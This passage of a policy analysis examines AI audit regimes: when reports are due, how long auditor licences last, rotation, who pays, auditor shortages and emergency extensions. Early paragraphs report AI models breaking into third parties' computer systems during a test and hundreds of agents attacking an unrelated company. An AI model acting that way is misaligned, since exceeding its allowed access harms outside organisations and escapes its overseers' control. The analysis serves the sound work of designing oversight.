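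The FRONTIER Act has no provision for a supplemental report or an ad hoc assessment to change when the next regular report is due. Supplemental reports come "in addition to" the regular ones, so in the example above, a supplemental report in June 2030 would leave the next regular report due by 1 September. The effect of an ad hoc assessment is less clear. An IVO might argue that it counts as an assessment report and restarts the six-month limit, but the Under Secretary could rule this out with a sentence in the regulations. The bill does let events bring forward the deadline for a simpler document, the yearly disclosure statement, which developers must renew early if the ownership of a model or other important details change.

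### Disputes, silence and constant releases

Vague triggers lead to disputes. The Hugging Face breach would probably count as a loss of control under the bill, since hundreds of agents attacked a company that had nothing to do with their task. Anthropic's incidents would be harder to classify. In July the company could have argued that its models were doing the exercise they had been given and that people had left a connection open. That argument was weaker by September, but the bill's 72-hour limit would have passed long before then. It would help to list a few events that always count, such as a model getting into a third party's computer system without permission, and leave the rest to the regulator's judgement. The review should also start while the company disputes the trigger, because a long argument would otherwise defeat its purpose.

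Strict triggers have the opposite problem, because they can make companies reluctant to look for incidents. Of the three organisations that Anthropic's models had broken into, two told Anthropic they had not noticed, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. If Anthropic had not searched its records, the break-ins might have gone unnoticed. A company that expects every discovery to bring an expensive audit and a fine has a good reason not to search. Wijk and colleagues similarly worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators at all. They admit that this affected some of their drafting and redaction choices, though they stand by their conclusions.

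One answer is to punish concealment much more heavily than the incident itself, and to give companies credit for problems they find and report. Another is to require companies to search for incidents. Anthropic only looked because OpenAI had disclosed its breach two days earlier, so a serious incident at one developer could trigger a search of records at all of them. The EU code already takes incidents involving similar models into account. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could probably order such searches, because an ad hoc assessment doesn't require an incident at the company under review.

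Frequent releases are the hardest problem in practice. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. If each had triggered a review as long as METR's 11-week study, reviewing at most four months of new models would have taken 33 weeks of work. That total excludes reviews of smaller changes to filters, tools and instructions.

If audit findings lapse separately, as Brundage and colleagues propose, auditors need to review again only the findings that a change affects. They can also screen changes first to decide which need a full review. Suppose Corvane makes 50 notable changes a year. Reviewing each for two weeks would take 100 weeks, but if the auditor spends one day on each and finds that only five need the full two weeks, the total falls to 20 weeks. The other changes can wait for the next scheduled audit, when the auditor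 should examine their combined effect. This works only if Corvane reports all 50 changes, so the auditor should also check the reported changes against the company's change logs.

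## How long should an auditor's own approval last?

An auditor who screens 50 changes a year at Corvane has to understand the company's newest models and be willing to criticise them. A government checks for both when it licenses the auditor, but either can fade before the licence expires.

An auditor's methods probably go out of date fastest. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations are getting less accurate as AI systems become more complex. An auditor who learned to test a chatbot's answers may have no good way to test hundreds of agents working together. Such an auditor could follow every step it promised in its licence application and still miss the main danger.

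An auditor can also become less independent over time. One who returns to Corvane every year makes friends there, gets used to its way of thinking and may hope to work there one day. Auditors also lose staff. If a fifth of a team leaves each year, only about half of the original members remain after three years. A small auditor may have a single biologist, and if a developer hires her, the auditor can no longer judge Corvane's biology filter, even if its licence still allows it to.

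### Approval that ends and approval that continues

An auditor approved for a fixed term has to show again that it is qualified, or lose its approval when the term ends. If approval is open-ended, the auditor keeps it until the government shows that the auditor no longer deserves it. Most current AI laws and bills make approval open-ended, while certification bodies are accredited for fixed terms.

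| Scheme | Does approval end on a set date? | Regular check on the auditor | How approval can end early |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No | A yearly report by the auditor | Procedures due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No, but there is a yearly fee | None stated | Removal after notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | No | Self-audits of independence, with details left to regulations | Revocation on any of six findings |
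| ISO/IEC 17011 (certification bodies) | Yes, after at most five years | Visits no more than two years apart | Suspension or withdrawal |
| US financial audit firms | No | Inspections every year or at least every three years | Loss of registration after disciplinary proceedings |

Open-ended approval lets a regulator act when something goes wrong and spares good auditors months of reapplying. But the regulator has to notice the problem, collect evidence and defend its decision on appeal, and it may prefer to leave a mediocre auditor alone. A fixed term makes the regulator review every auditor, including those nobody has complained about. But if there are only three auditors, the regulator will find it very hard to refuse to renew one, just as college accreditors hesitate to refuse renewal because of the effect on students.

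A regulator can combine the two by setting an end date and keeping the power to withdraw approval earlier. A fixed term without that power would be much worse than either, because a regulator that discovered fraud in the first month might have to wait years to end the approval.

### California dropped its three-year term

Under the original 2025 version of SB 813, the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, for renewable three-year terms (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). If someone injured by a certified model sued, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. A developer would therefore have had a strong reason to want its certifier's designation renewed.

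Governor Gavin Newsom signed a very different version on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), sets no term. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must write the criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) and the procedures for suspending or terminating a designation. Those procedures must consider six kinds of problem:

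- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentation in the application, audit reports or disclosures
- conflicts of interest
- poor record-keeping
- conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity

Outdated methods are not on the list, although the agency could perhaps treat them as a matter of competence.

Each IVO must also report once a year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, on relevant changes in its governance or funding, and on anything that has changed since its application. The first report comes no sooner than 12 months after designation. The reports are useful, but the Act doesn't require the agency to decide anything when it receives one, so an IVO could accurately describe the same ageing tests five years in a row and keep its designation.

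The Act doesn't require anyone to hire an IVO or have an audit before developing or releasing an AI system. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. Corvane can therefore ignore every designated IVO without breaking this law. It also has less to gain from hiring one than it would have had under the 2025 draft, because a court may now consider an audit done to the state's standards but doesn't have to accept it as proof of anything.

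The loss of the fixed term matters less in a voluntary scheme, because no developer has to stop work if its IVO loses the designation. It would matter much more if a later law required developers to use designated IVOs, because legislators would then be relying on a status that nobody had to re-examine.

### A register is not a test of competence

From 1 January 2029, a companion law, AB 1405, will require anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California to register with the same agency first. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether Corvane follows its safety framework as California law requires would probably count. A test of what Corvane's latest model can do might not, so some evaluators may never need to register.

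The agency charges registered auditors a yearly fee, but the Act sets no term for registration and no test for renewal. An auditor must describe its services, list its accreditations and submit its standard procedure. It must also update the agency within 90 days if a change makes the published information materially wrong. That information needn't list staff, so an auditor whose only biologist leaves may have nothing to update.

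The agency may investigate when someone reports a violation, but New York City's experience suggests that complaints are a weak way to find careless auditors. Officials there received two complaints in two years about automated hiring tools. An auditor's employees are best placed to complain, and AB 1405 protects them from retaliation. Corvane has little reason to report an auditor for being too lenient.

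The register still has some value. Auditors must keep the evidence behind their findings for ten years, and their reports must disclose what they could not examine, so an investigator could reconstruct a bad audit long afterwards. Licensed accountants can satisfy the reporting and independence rules by following their own professional standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them. This spares accounting firms from following two sets of rules, but an accountancy board may not know much about testing AI models.

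### The federal bill and obsolete methods

Under the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, an applicant for an IVO licence would have to explain how its tests will keep pace with changes in AI. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to revoke the licence on finding that technology had made the IVO's methods obsolete. Other grounds for revocation include a misleading application, failing to follow the promised methods in a way that seriously impairs the IVO's work, and a change that compromises its independence from the AI industry.

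In the US House of Representatives text, the bill's licensing provisions set no licence term and no limit on how long an IVO may serve the same developer. The Under Secretary could probably add a term by regulation. Without one, the bill sets no deadline for checking whether an IVO's methods still work. Expert panels could advise on revoking a licence, but the bill leaves the procedure for forming them to the Under Secretary. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs, but it would cover the market as a whole and not re-test each one.

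Revocation is also a poor response to obsolete methods. IVOs will probably use similar tests, so a new kind of model could make all of their methods obsolete at once. If the Under Secretary then revoked every licence, the largest developers would have no lawful assessor just when the new models needed assessing. It would be better to start by giving IVOs a deadline to replace the obsolete tests and barring them from relying on those tests in the meantime. The bill allows for this, because it calls for regulations on when an IVO must take corrective action as well as when it must lose its licence.

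The licence matters more than usual because the bill would largely protect IVOs from lawsuits. If a model that a licensed IVO had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. The case for this protection is that few organisations would assess a frontier model if one mistake could bankrupt them. But the protection also removes one of the usual penalties for careless work, so the regulator has to do more to deter it.

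Fathom (2026), a non-profit that sponsored SB 813, argues for competing verifiers whose licences the government can revoke when their work "does not hold up in the field". It wants the government to judge results instead of writing one testing method into law. Judging results makes sense for frequent failures, but catastrophes are too rare to show which auditors are good. If each of six developers had a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster each year, a disaster would happen about once every 167 years. A poor auditor could easily keep a clean record for its whole existence, so the regulator also has to inspect how auditors do their work.

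### How other fields inspect their auditors

National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain, inspect the certification bodies that issue ISO certificates, under an international standard called ISO/IEC 17011. An accreditation cycle lasts at most five years, with visits no more than two years apart. Assessors read the certification body's files, interview its staff and watch its auditors during real audits, where they can learn things they couldn't from an application, such as whether an auditor accepts a vague answer.

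ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for bodies that certify AI management systems, including what their auditors must know about AI. Schellman certified Anthropic six months earlier, in January 2025. This shows that there was demand for AI certificates before there was an agreed way to assess the bodies issuing them, though it doesn't mean Schellman did poor work. The standard covers management systems, so an auditor could meet it without being able to tell whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

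Financial audit firms in the United States face stricter oversight. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The board inspects a firm every year if it audits more than 100 public companies, and at least once every three years if it audits 100 or fewer. A firm's registration with the board doesn't expire, so inspections mostly take the place of renewal.

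The inspectors found that 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, and 39% in 2024, had at least one deficiency so serious that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The board deliberately picks many risky audits, so these figures overstate the problem across the profession. Even so, an experienced profession with detailed standards falls short often enough that a single check at the licensing stage looks inadequate for AI auditors.

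Inspections of auditors can fail in the same ways as audits. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG's US firm obtained confidential lists of the audits that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board planned to inspect, partly by hiring people from the board, and used them to improve its files before the inspections. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI regulator would face a similar risk, because inspectors, auditors and developers will all recruit from the same small group of specialists.

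Copying the financial thresholds would be a mistake. No AI auditor is likely to have more than 100 frontier developers as clients, so each would fall into the three-year group even if it audited the most dangerous models. With so few audits, a regulator could inspect every AI auditor yearly and watch part of at least one audit by each. It could give a new auditor, which has no record to judge, a two-year licence and then renew it for up to four years at a time. These lengths are a judgement, and they matter less than the yearly inspection. A change of test methods or the loss of a key specialist should prompt an earlier check.

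### Changing the people and changing the firm

Even a well-qualified auditor can serve the same client for too long. Rotation limits the length of that service, either for the person leading the audit or for the whole firm. These two options have quite different drawbacks.

US law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to hand over after five years, but the firm can stay indefinitely. In the EU, a listed company must normally change its audit firm after ten years, though countries may allow up to 20 if the company invites competing bids. The US audit oversight board also considered requiring companies to change audit firms, but dropped the idea after heavy opposition, including a 321 to 62 House vote in 2013 to forbid such a rule.

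The best evidence for rotating individual auditors comes from factories rather than AI companies. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers to global brands. Audit teams reported fewer violations when a member had visited the factory before, and when the factory paid for the audit. Part of the drop with returning auditors could reflect factories fixing faults after an earlier visit, so it doesn't prove that familiar auditors were too lenient.

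Lennox, Wu and Zhang's *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014) looked at financial audits in China. Auditors demanded more corrections to companies' accounts in a departing partner's last year, which suggests that partners work more carefully when they know a successor will soon read their files. Auditors also demanded more corrections in the new partner's first year, which suggests that a newcomer spots things the old partner missed.

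Changing the whole audit firm looks less attractive. In *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) studied Italy, which has long required such changes. New firms spent about 17% more hours than expected in their first year, and the quality of the accounts was lower in the first three years after a change than later. Defenders of firm rotation can reply that it is meant to prevent rare, disastrous collusion, which would hardly affect average measures of quality. That is a fair point, but it also makes the benefit very hard to demonstrate.

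For AI developers, the case for replacing individual auditors seems stronger than the case for replacing audit firms. A new lead auditor can ask new questions while colleagues still remember where Corvane keeps its logs and which repairs it promised. A new firm probably has more to learn than it would in accounting, because every developer has its own training systems and safeguards, and there are no common rules for documenting them.

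California's rules restrict job moves between auditors and developers but don't require rotation. Under AB 1405, an auditor can't assign someone to audit work for which that person was responsible at the developer in the previous 12 months. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the client within 12 months of finishing an audit. The enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so they could apply as soon as they finish.

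### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Rotation does little good if the developer can pick a lenient auditor each time. X changed its auditor after a critical first report under the EU's Digital Services Act, and a rotation rule would have given it a respectable reason for the change. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, pointed out in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that supposedly independent evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate. SB 813 lets the assessed company pay its IVO at market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

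Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement in Gujarat, over the same period as their experiment on inspection rates there. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) covers 473 industrial plants that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For about half of the plants, chosen at random, the researchers changed the rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
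- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- Independent technicians went back to some plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors alone do not explain the improvement.

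This effect is much larger than the one Duflo and colleagues found from doubling the regulator's own inspections. The two experiments tested different kinds of check, so they don't prove that independence always matters more than frequency. But they are a good reason to change who chooses and pays the auditor before requiring more audits.

The experiment can't show which change had the most effect, because the first three started together. It would also apply better to some parts of an AI audit than to others. A second team could pull the same filter logs as Corvane's auditor and check whether the numbers match. It could also repeat an adequacy assessment, but a disagreement about which threats were most serious wouldn't show that either team had been dishonest.

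Central payment should be easy to arrange for so few companies. Six yearly audits at $2 million each would cost $12 million, and repeat checks costing a tenth as much would bring the total to $13.2 million, or $2.2 million per developer. Anthropic similarly suggested government or pooled funding for evaluators, and exploring a licensing system for them, in its June 2026 policy framework, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

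### Are there enough auditors to rotate?

No official count of qualified AI auditors exists. Business groups opposing AB 1405 called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" in a letter that the Assembly committee quotes. They had a reason to exaggerate, but people who favour audits also worry about a shortage. Irwin (2026) reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that too few people have the right skills for a strong system such as the one proposed in Massachusetts, where IVOs would see models before release. Training more may take longer than many expect.

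CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes the evaluators as a handful of small groups, mostly non-profits, with no settled source of money. The available figures are small and come from different dates:

| Organisation | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Six people embedded at Anthropic (October 2026) | About $17 million from one group of donors (2024) |
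| Apollo Research | Six people assigned to OpenAI for four months (November 2026) | Not established |
| AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes auditing but doesn't audit developers | 14 planned | $7.5 million raised towards a $13 million goal (January 2026) |
| UK AI Security Institute (government) | Over 100 technical staff (2025) | About £66 million a year (2025) |

A new audit firm needs extra time in its first year, so frequent rotation would add hours, but the increase would be manageable. Yearly audits of six developers would need 12 full-time specialists, according to the earlier estimate based on Apollo's visit to OpenAI.

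| Extra work in a new firm's first year | Specialists needed, new firm every 3 years | Specialists needed, new firm every 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 17%, as in Italy | 12.7 | 12.4 |
| 50% | 14 | 13.2 |
| 100% | 16 | 14.4 |

Finding a second or third suitable firm for each developer is harder. Suppose three firms are good enough to audit Corvane. One of them also sells Corvane's AI tools to businesses, and another has just hired Corvane's former head of safeguards to lead its audits. That leaves one firm without a conflict. Once it has served as Corvane's auditor, a rule requiring a new firm would force Corvane to choose a conflicted auditor or a weak one. Random assignment has the same problem, because there is only one suitable firm to draw from.

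Replacing individual auditors is feasible sooner than replacing whole firms. An audit firm with a dozen specialists could change the lead auditor every three years and replace two of the six team members each year. A firm with only six specialists would struggle to do this, but it could borrow a lead auditor from another firm or have an outside specialist re-check its most important findings. Regulators could publish a date for compulsory firm rotation but enforce the rule only when each developer can choose from at least three qualified firms without conflicts of interest. New firms would then have a reason to train people, because they could expect clients to become available.

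## Should an emergency postpone a renewal deadline?

A shortage of auditors can last for years, but an epidemic, a war or a flood can also keep auditors away at a few days' notice. In 2020 the pandemic kept inspectors away in most industries at once. The organisations in charge had to let certificates lapse, extend them or check in some other way, and they mostly extended them. The evidence on the results comes from certified companies, hospitals, nursing homes and medical devices, and only some of it applies to AI developers.

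### Certificates without visits

The firms that issue ISO certificates already had guidance for emergencies. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), a worldwide association of accreditation bodies, had published it in 2011 as ID 3. IAF (2011) defines an extraordinary event as one beyond the organisation's control, such as war, strikes, pandemics, floods or malicious hacking.

Under ID 3, the certification body first asks the organisation when it will work normally again and how badly the event has disrupted its management system. If the risk looks low, auditors can rely for a short time on documents, such as internal audit results. They may then postpone the first yearly surveillance audit, or extend a certificate past its expiry date, normally by no more than six months. An organisation that doesn't complete recertification in that time has to start again with a full initial audit.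 The renewed certificate expires on the same date as it would have without the extension. If the certification body can't contact the organisation, it follows its usual procedure for suspending or withdrawing the certificate.

An IAF advisory committee saw that this procedure was too slow for a pandemic. IAF's *Impact of COVID-19* (2020), dated 21 February, explains that ID 3 was designed for one organisation in trouble, and that too many would be affected to assess each individually. The committee proposed extending fixed audit dates by up to six months, for a whole country or industry if necessary, and then reviewing the situation. Certification bodies would still have to document that the epidemic had affected each client, and do at least part of the audit remotely where possible. By May, according to IAF (2020), accreditation and certification bodies were rescheduling audits or doing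 them remotely under ID 3.

IAF (2022) told members to use the pandemic guidance again after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the current emergency policy of India's accreditation body, NABCB (2026), still refers to it. UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, revised its own policy in light of the pandemic, and its *Management of extraordinary events or circumstances* (2023) keeps the six-month limit for recertification. After six months, the certification body should suspend the certificate. If the emergency is still preventing normal work, UKAS and the certification body instead agree what to do case by case. That exception is understandable, but it removes the limit in the longest emergencies, when the old evidence is least reliable. UKAS gives no figures on how organisations with extended certificates did when auditors returned, so the six-month limit seems to be a judgement.

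### Hospitals without surveyors

The Joint Commission stopped its regular surveys of US hospitals on 16 March 2020. It told hospitals that it had no restart date, that a few surveys might continue in high-risk situations, and that accreditation would continue without disruption if it passed its due date (Joint Commission, 2020). The extension was therefore automatic and had no fixed end.

This decision was reasonable in the first weeks, because surveyors could have spread the virus and hospitals needed their staff for patients. Surveys restarted in June, beginning in areas with little COVID-19. *Joint Commission to resume surveys in June*, from Becker's Hospital Review, quotes the commission as saying it would "not retroactively review compliance". Hospitals could hardly have followed every normal rule that spring, but this policy also meant that surveyors wouldn't go back over the months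 they had missed.

Meanwhile, the risk of infection in hospitals had grown, and surveyors usually check infection control. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, asked accreditors to make special infection-control surveys but could not require them. The accreditors made none, according to *CMS's Controls Related to Hospital Preparedness for an Emerging Infectious Disease*, a later report by the health department's (HHS) Office of Inspector General. By 17 August 2020, state inspectors had made such surveys at only about 13% of accredited hospitals, and at none in 13 states.

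The number of ordinary surveys fell sharply too. Accreditors completed 148 of their three-yearly surveys between 4 March and 17 August (Healthcare Finance News, *OIG says CMS lacks authority to ensure hospital safety during pandemics*). If surveys were spread evenly over the cycle, the roughly 4,200 accredited hospitals would have had about 640 in that time. In the 2021 fiscal year, CMS also suspended its validation surveys, which check the accreditors' work.

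CMS replaced the blanket suspension with suspensions for individual hospitals. The last national suspension of hospital surveys expired on 23 March 2021. In a letter that June, CMS's chief medical officer, Fleisher (2021), said that a hospital facing a local surge could ask for a short suspension. CMS would consider whether the hospital had asked the state for help, how many of its staff were treating COVID-19 patients and whether it had activated its emergency plan. The hospital had to ask before surveyors arrived, because CMS would not recall them once they were on site. Complaints of an immediate threat to patients would still lead to a survey.

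An AI law could copy most of this. It should also let the regulator order a narrow check of whatever risk the emergency has increased, a power CMS lacked. The FRONTIER Act would allow this for the largest developers by letting the Under Secretary order an ad hoc assessment at any time.

### The nursing-home backlog

US states must inspect each nursing home within 15 months of its last standard survey, and the statewide average interval must be 12 months or less. The president's emergency declaration on 13 March 2020 triggered a power to change such deadlines (CMS, 2022). CMS suspended standard surveys that month, while inspectors continued to check infection control and investigate the most serious complaints. In August it let states restart standard surveys as soon as they had the staff and protective equipment.

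The effects of the five-month suspension lasted for years. The share of nursing homes that had gone at least 16 months without a standard survey rose from 8% in June 2020 to 71% (10,913 of 15,295 homes) by 31 May 2021, according to HHS Office of Inspector General's *States' Backlogs of Standard Surveys of Nursing Homes Grew Substantially* (2021). The share ranged from 22% in New Mexico to 96% in Connecticut. Some states had struggled to meet the 15-month limit even before the pandemic, and some feared that the backlog would take years to clear, according to a legal summary on JD Supra.

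In November 2021 CMS told the states that they didn't need to make up the surveys they had missed. CMS's *Changes to COVID-19 Survey Activities and Increased Oversight in Nursing Homes* (2021) gives the example of a survey due in April 2020 that inspectors did in August 2021. The next one was due by the end of October 2022, counted from the late survey. CMS recommended starting with homes that had a history of problems such as abuse or too few staff. It let inspectors skip a few usual tasks, such as watching residents eat, unless something pointed to a problem. States could also close the least serious complaints in the backlog without investigating them.

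*Nursing Home Oversight Trends During COVID-19 and the Current Survey Backlog* (2024) gives the average time between each home's two latest standard surveys, both when the memo came out and two years later.

| Type of nursing home | November 2021 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest rating (one star) | 16.2 months | 20.7 months |
| Highest rating (five stars) | 15.9 months | 21.5 months |
| Recent finding of immediate danger to residents | 16 months | Over 20 months |
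| In the federal programme for the worst performers | Over 13.5 months | Under 10.5 months |

These figures probably exaggerate how much things worsened after 2021. If inspectors last visited a home in 2019, its long wait entered the average only when they came back, so some of the increase reflects earlier delays. But the table shows that states did little to inspect the worst homes first. Apart from the 88 homes in the federal programme, which should have had a survey every six months, the best and worst homes waited almost equally long. The study points to staff shortages, high turnover and inexperienced inspectors.

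Investigating complaints was only a partial substitute. According to the same study, homes with more dementia patients have fewer substantiated complaints, but those residents may be the least able to report poor care. Incident reports from an AI developer have a similar weakness, because they cover only what someone noticed and was willing to report.

An AI regulator would have a handful of developers to catch up on instead of 15,000 nursing homes. It could still face a backlog if the same few specialists had to do all the postponed audits at once, so a decision to extend a deadline should specify which team will do the late audit and when.

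### Medical devices and too few assessors

The EU began extending deadlines for medical devices because of the pandemic but continued mainly for another reason. A 2017 regulation set stricter rules and required manufacturers to replace their old certificates with new ones from "notified bodies", the private firms that assess devices. The rules were due to apply from 26 May 2020, but the EU postponed them by a year because of the pandemic. It still planned for the last old certificates to expire in May 2024.

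There were too few notified bodies to meet that date. When the European Commission proposed another extension in January 2023, it reported that manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications by the previous October and received 1,990 new certificates. More than 17,000 old certificates were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. The EU then allowed manufacturers to use old certificates until the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices, including many implants, and until the end of 2028 for others. Diagnostic tests, which have their own regulation, got extensions in 2022 and 2024.

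To qualify for the extension, a manufacturer had to apply for a new certificate by 26 May 2024 and sign a contract with a notified body by 26 September 2024. The manufacturer could not significantly change the device's design or purpose, and the device could not pose an unacceptable risk. Notified bodies also had to keep monitoring devices that relied on old certificates.

Without the extension, hospitals might have lost devices that worked well because nobody had time to assess them. The argument against the extension is that manufacturers who paid to meet the original deadline gained little over those who waited, and that companies learn from repeated extensions to expect another. The conditions partly address this, because a company had to join the queue for assessment and leave its product largely unchanged. Still, a delay of more than three and a half years is extraordinarily long, and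 it would make no sense for AI models, which may not be in use that long.

### Can a remote audit replace a visit?

The accreditation bodies accept remote audits, at least in part. UKAS relays IAF's view that auditors can do even a complete initial audit remotely if they explain their methods. This shows that remote audits are practical, but it doesn't show how many faults they miss. Ofsted's remote monitoring of English schools is a discouraging example, but Ofsted had much less information than an auditor can get from live interviews and internal records.

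Remote auditing should suit an AI developer better than a factory in some ways. An auditor can read filter logs, check which version of a model is running and watch a test over a secure connection. Interviews work less well, because the auditor can't see whether a manager is sitting behind the camera. Physical security is even harder to check remotely, since the auditor of a data centre would see only what someone chose to film.

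The Illinois General Assembly lets a developer require the auditor to read material on the developer's premises and forbid copying. This protects trade secrets, but if a flood closes the building, the auditor may be unable to read the material elsewhere. The developer and auditor should therefore agree in advance on a second secure site or a protected remote connection.

A remote check that misses many lapses can still be worthwhile if a full audit follows. Suppose the full audit is six months late and would find every lapse, while a remote check on the original date would find 60% of them (an invented figure). A lapse that exists on that date would then last another 2.4 months on average, instead of six. If the remote check replaced the full audit, the lapses it missed would last until a later audit found them.

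### Four reasons for a late audit

The right response to a missed audit deadline depends on whether the cause was a disaster, a government shutdown, a lack of auditors or a crisis of the developer's own making.

If an earthquake closes one of Corvane's offices in the month of the company's audit, an extension is fair. But Corvane should have to show how the earthquake prevents the audit, since a company with three other offices may be able to host the auditor at one of them. The auditor could also start with the parts of the audit that don't depend on the damaged building.

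A government shutdown affects much less. The US government partly closed for 43 days in autumn 2025, but a private auditor could have worked throughout. Only the steps that need an official, such as licensing an auditor or receiving a confidential report, should wait, and their deadlines could move by the number of days the office was closed. The extension must be automatic, because there may be nobody at work to approve it. Corvane can publish its report on its own website during a shutdown.

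Developers can usually foresee a shortage of auditors. Before granting more time, a regulator could require Corvane to prove that it contacted every qualified firm at least six months ahead and signed with the first one available. Turning down an available auditor for being strict would not count as a shortage. Refusing all extensions would give developers a stronger reason to pay for training new auditors, but training takes time, and a refusal could push Corvane towards an unqualified firm. It would be better to do the riskiest part of the audit on time and postpone the rest, much as CMS let inspectors shorten their surveys.

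If the developer caused the emergency, the audit should usually come sooner. ID 3 lists malicious hacking among events beyond an organisation's control, which may be right for a furniture factory. But the theft of a frontier developer's model could be evidence of the weak security that auditors are supposed to look for, so a rule copied from ID 3 might postpone the audit when it is most needed.

Corvane could reply that the engineers who must talk to the auditor are busy containing the damage. That justifies a delay of days, but not months. Establishing who was at fault may also take weeks, so the regulator could allow a pause of up to two weeks before deciding fault. The auditor would then start with the incident. Halting dangerous model tests, as Anthropic did in July 2026, needn't halt the rest of an audit.

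### What current AI rules allow

Illinois's SB 315 has no provision for extending or waiving the yearly audit. It allows a different schedule only for the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. But the Act's one clear deadline is for hiring the auditor, and a disaster such as an earthquake would rarely stop a developer from signing that contract.

The attorney general could decide not to sue over a late audit, and the penalty depends on how severe the violation is. That flexibility is useful, but a developer can't count on it, and the public might never learn that an audit was late. If a developer has chosen to follow a federal law that Illinois accepts as equivalent, an extension under that law would probably count in Illinois too.

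The FRONTIER Act doesn't clearly allow a renewal deadline to be postponed in an emergency. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office mentions no extension for a late audit, and it describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking power as narrow.

The EU code of practice lets a signatory give the AI Office its safety report on a model up to 15 business days late, if the office thinks the signatory is acting in good faith and the signatory provides an interim report without delay. This seems a sensible pattern for short delays, because the regulator still gets some information in the meantime.

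The EU AI Act allows certificates for "high-risk" AI systems to be extended only after a reassessment, so an emergency alone isn't enough. There is an exception if the assessor, called a notified body, loses its official status. Its certificates can then stay valid for nine months if the national authority confirms there is no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and another notified body takes responsibility for the systems. The authority can extend this in three-month periods, up to a total of twelve months. In exceptional cases, such as a threat to public security, a national authority can also allow a particular system onto the market for a limited time before its assessment is finished. Neither exception covers audits of frontier developers as companies.

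### Who should decide, and for how long?

Extending a renewal deadline protects the developer from a penalty, and it also lets customers and officials keep relying on an old audit finding. A regulator can be generous about the penalty, since punishing a company for a delay caused by an earthquake achieves nothing. It should be much stricter about how long people may rely on the finding, because the evidence gets older whatever the reason for the delay.

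Automatic extensions, like the Joint Commission's in 2020, are fast and treat everyone alike, but they also go to organisations that don't need them. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so a regulator could easily decide each case within a week or two. Automatic extensions therefore make sense for AI mainly when the regulator itself can't work.

The developer shouldn't decide whether to postpone the deadline, because it benefits from the delay. ID 3 leaves the decision largely to the certification body, which knows the client well but may not want to lose its business. A regulator is more independent but knows less about whether, say, Corvane's logs are still accessible. The regulator could get written advice from the auditor before deciding, then publish both the advice and the decision. For a voluntary schedule such as that of Anthropic's Risk Reports, a body outside management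 could take the regulator's role, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an obvious candidate.

A six-month extension is too long for most AI audits. It adds a sixth to the term of a three-year certificate, and the same proportion would add two months to a yearly audit and one month to a six-monthly report. (ID 3 doesn't apply this proportion consistently, since it also allows six months on the first yearly surveillance audit.) If the length of task AI models can handle keeps doubling every four months, it will grow 2.8-fold in six months, so a finding about what Corvane's models can do could be badly out of date by the end of the extension.

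The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders suggest how to make an exception end by itself, although they restrict models rather than extend audits. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or limit the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on a fresh finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary would have to lift it as soon as the developer met them or the risk passed.

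A regulator could grant audit extensions in the same way. If a yearly report was due on 31 March 2030, a quick first decision could move the deadline to 15 May. A written finding that the emergency still prevented the audit could add up to 90 days, moving the deadline to as late as 13 August. However, the developer should have to justify the delay, whereas at a hearing on an emergency order the Secretary would have to justify the restriction.

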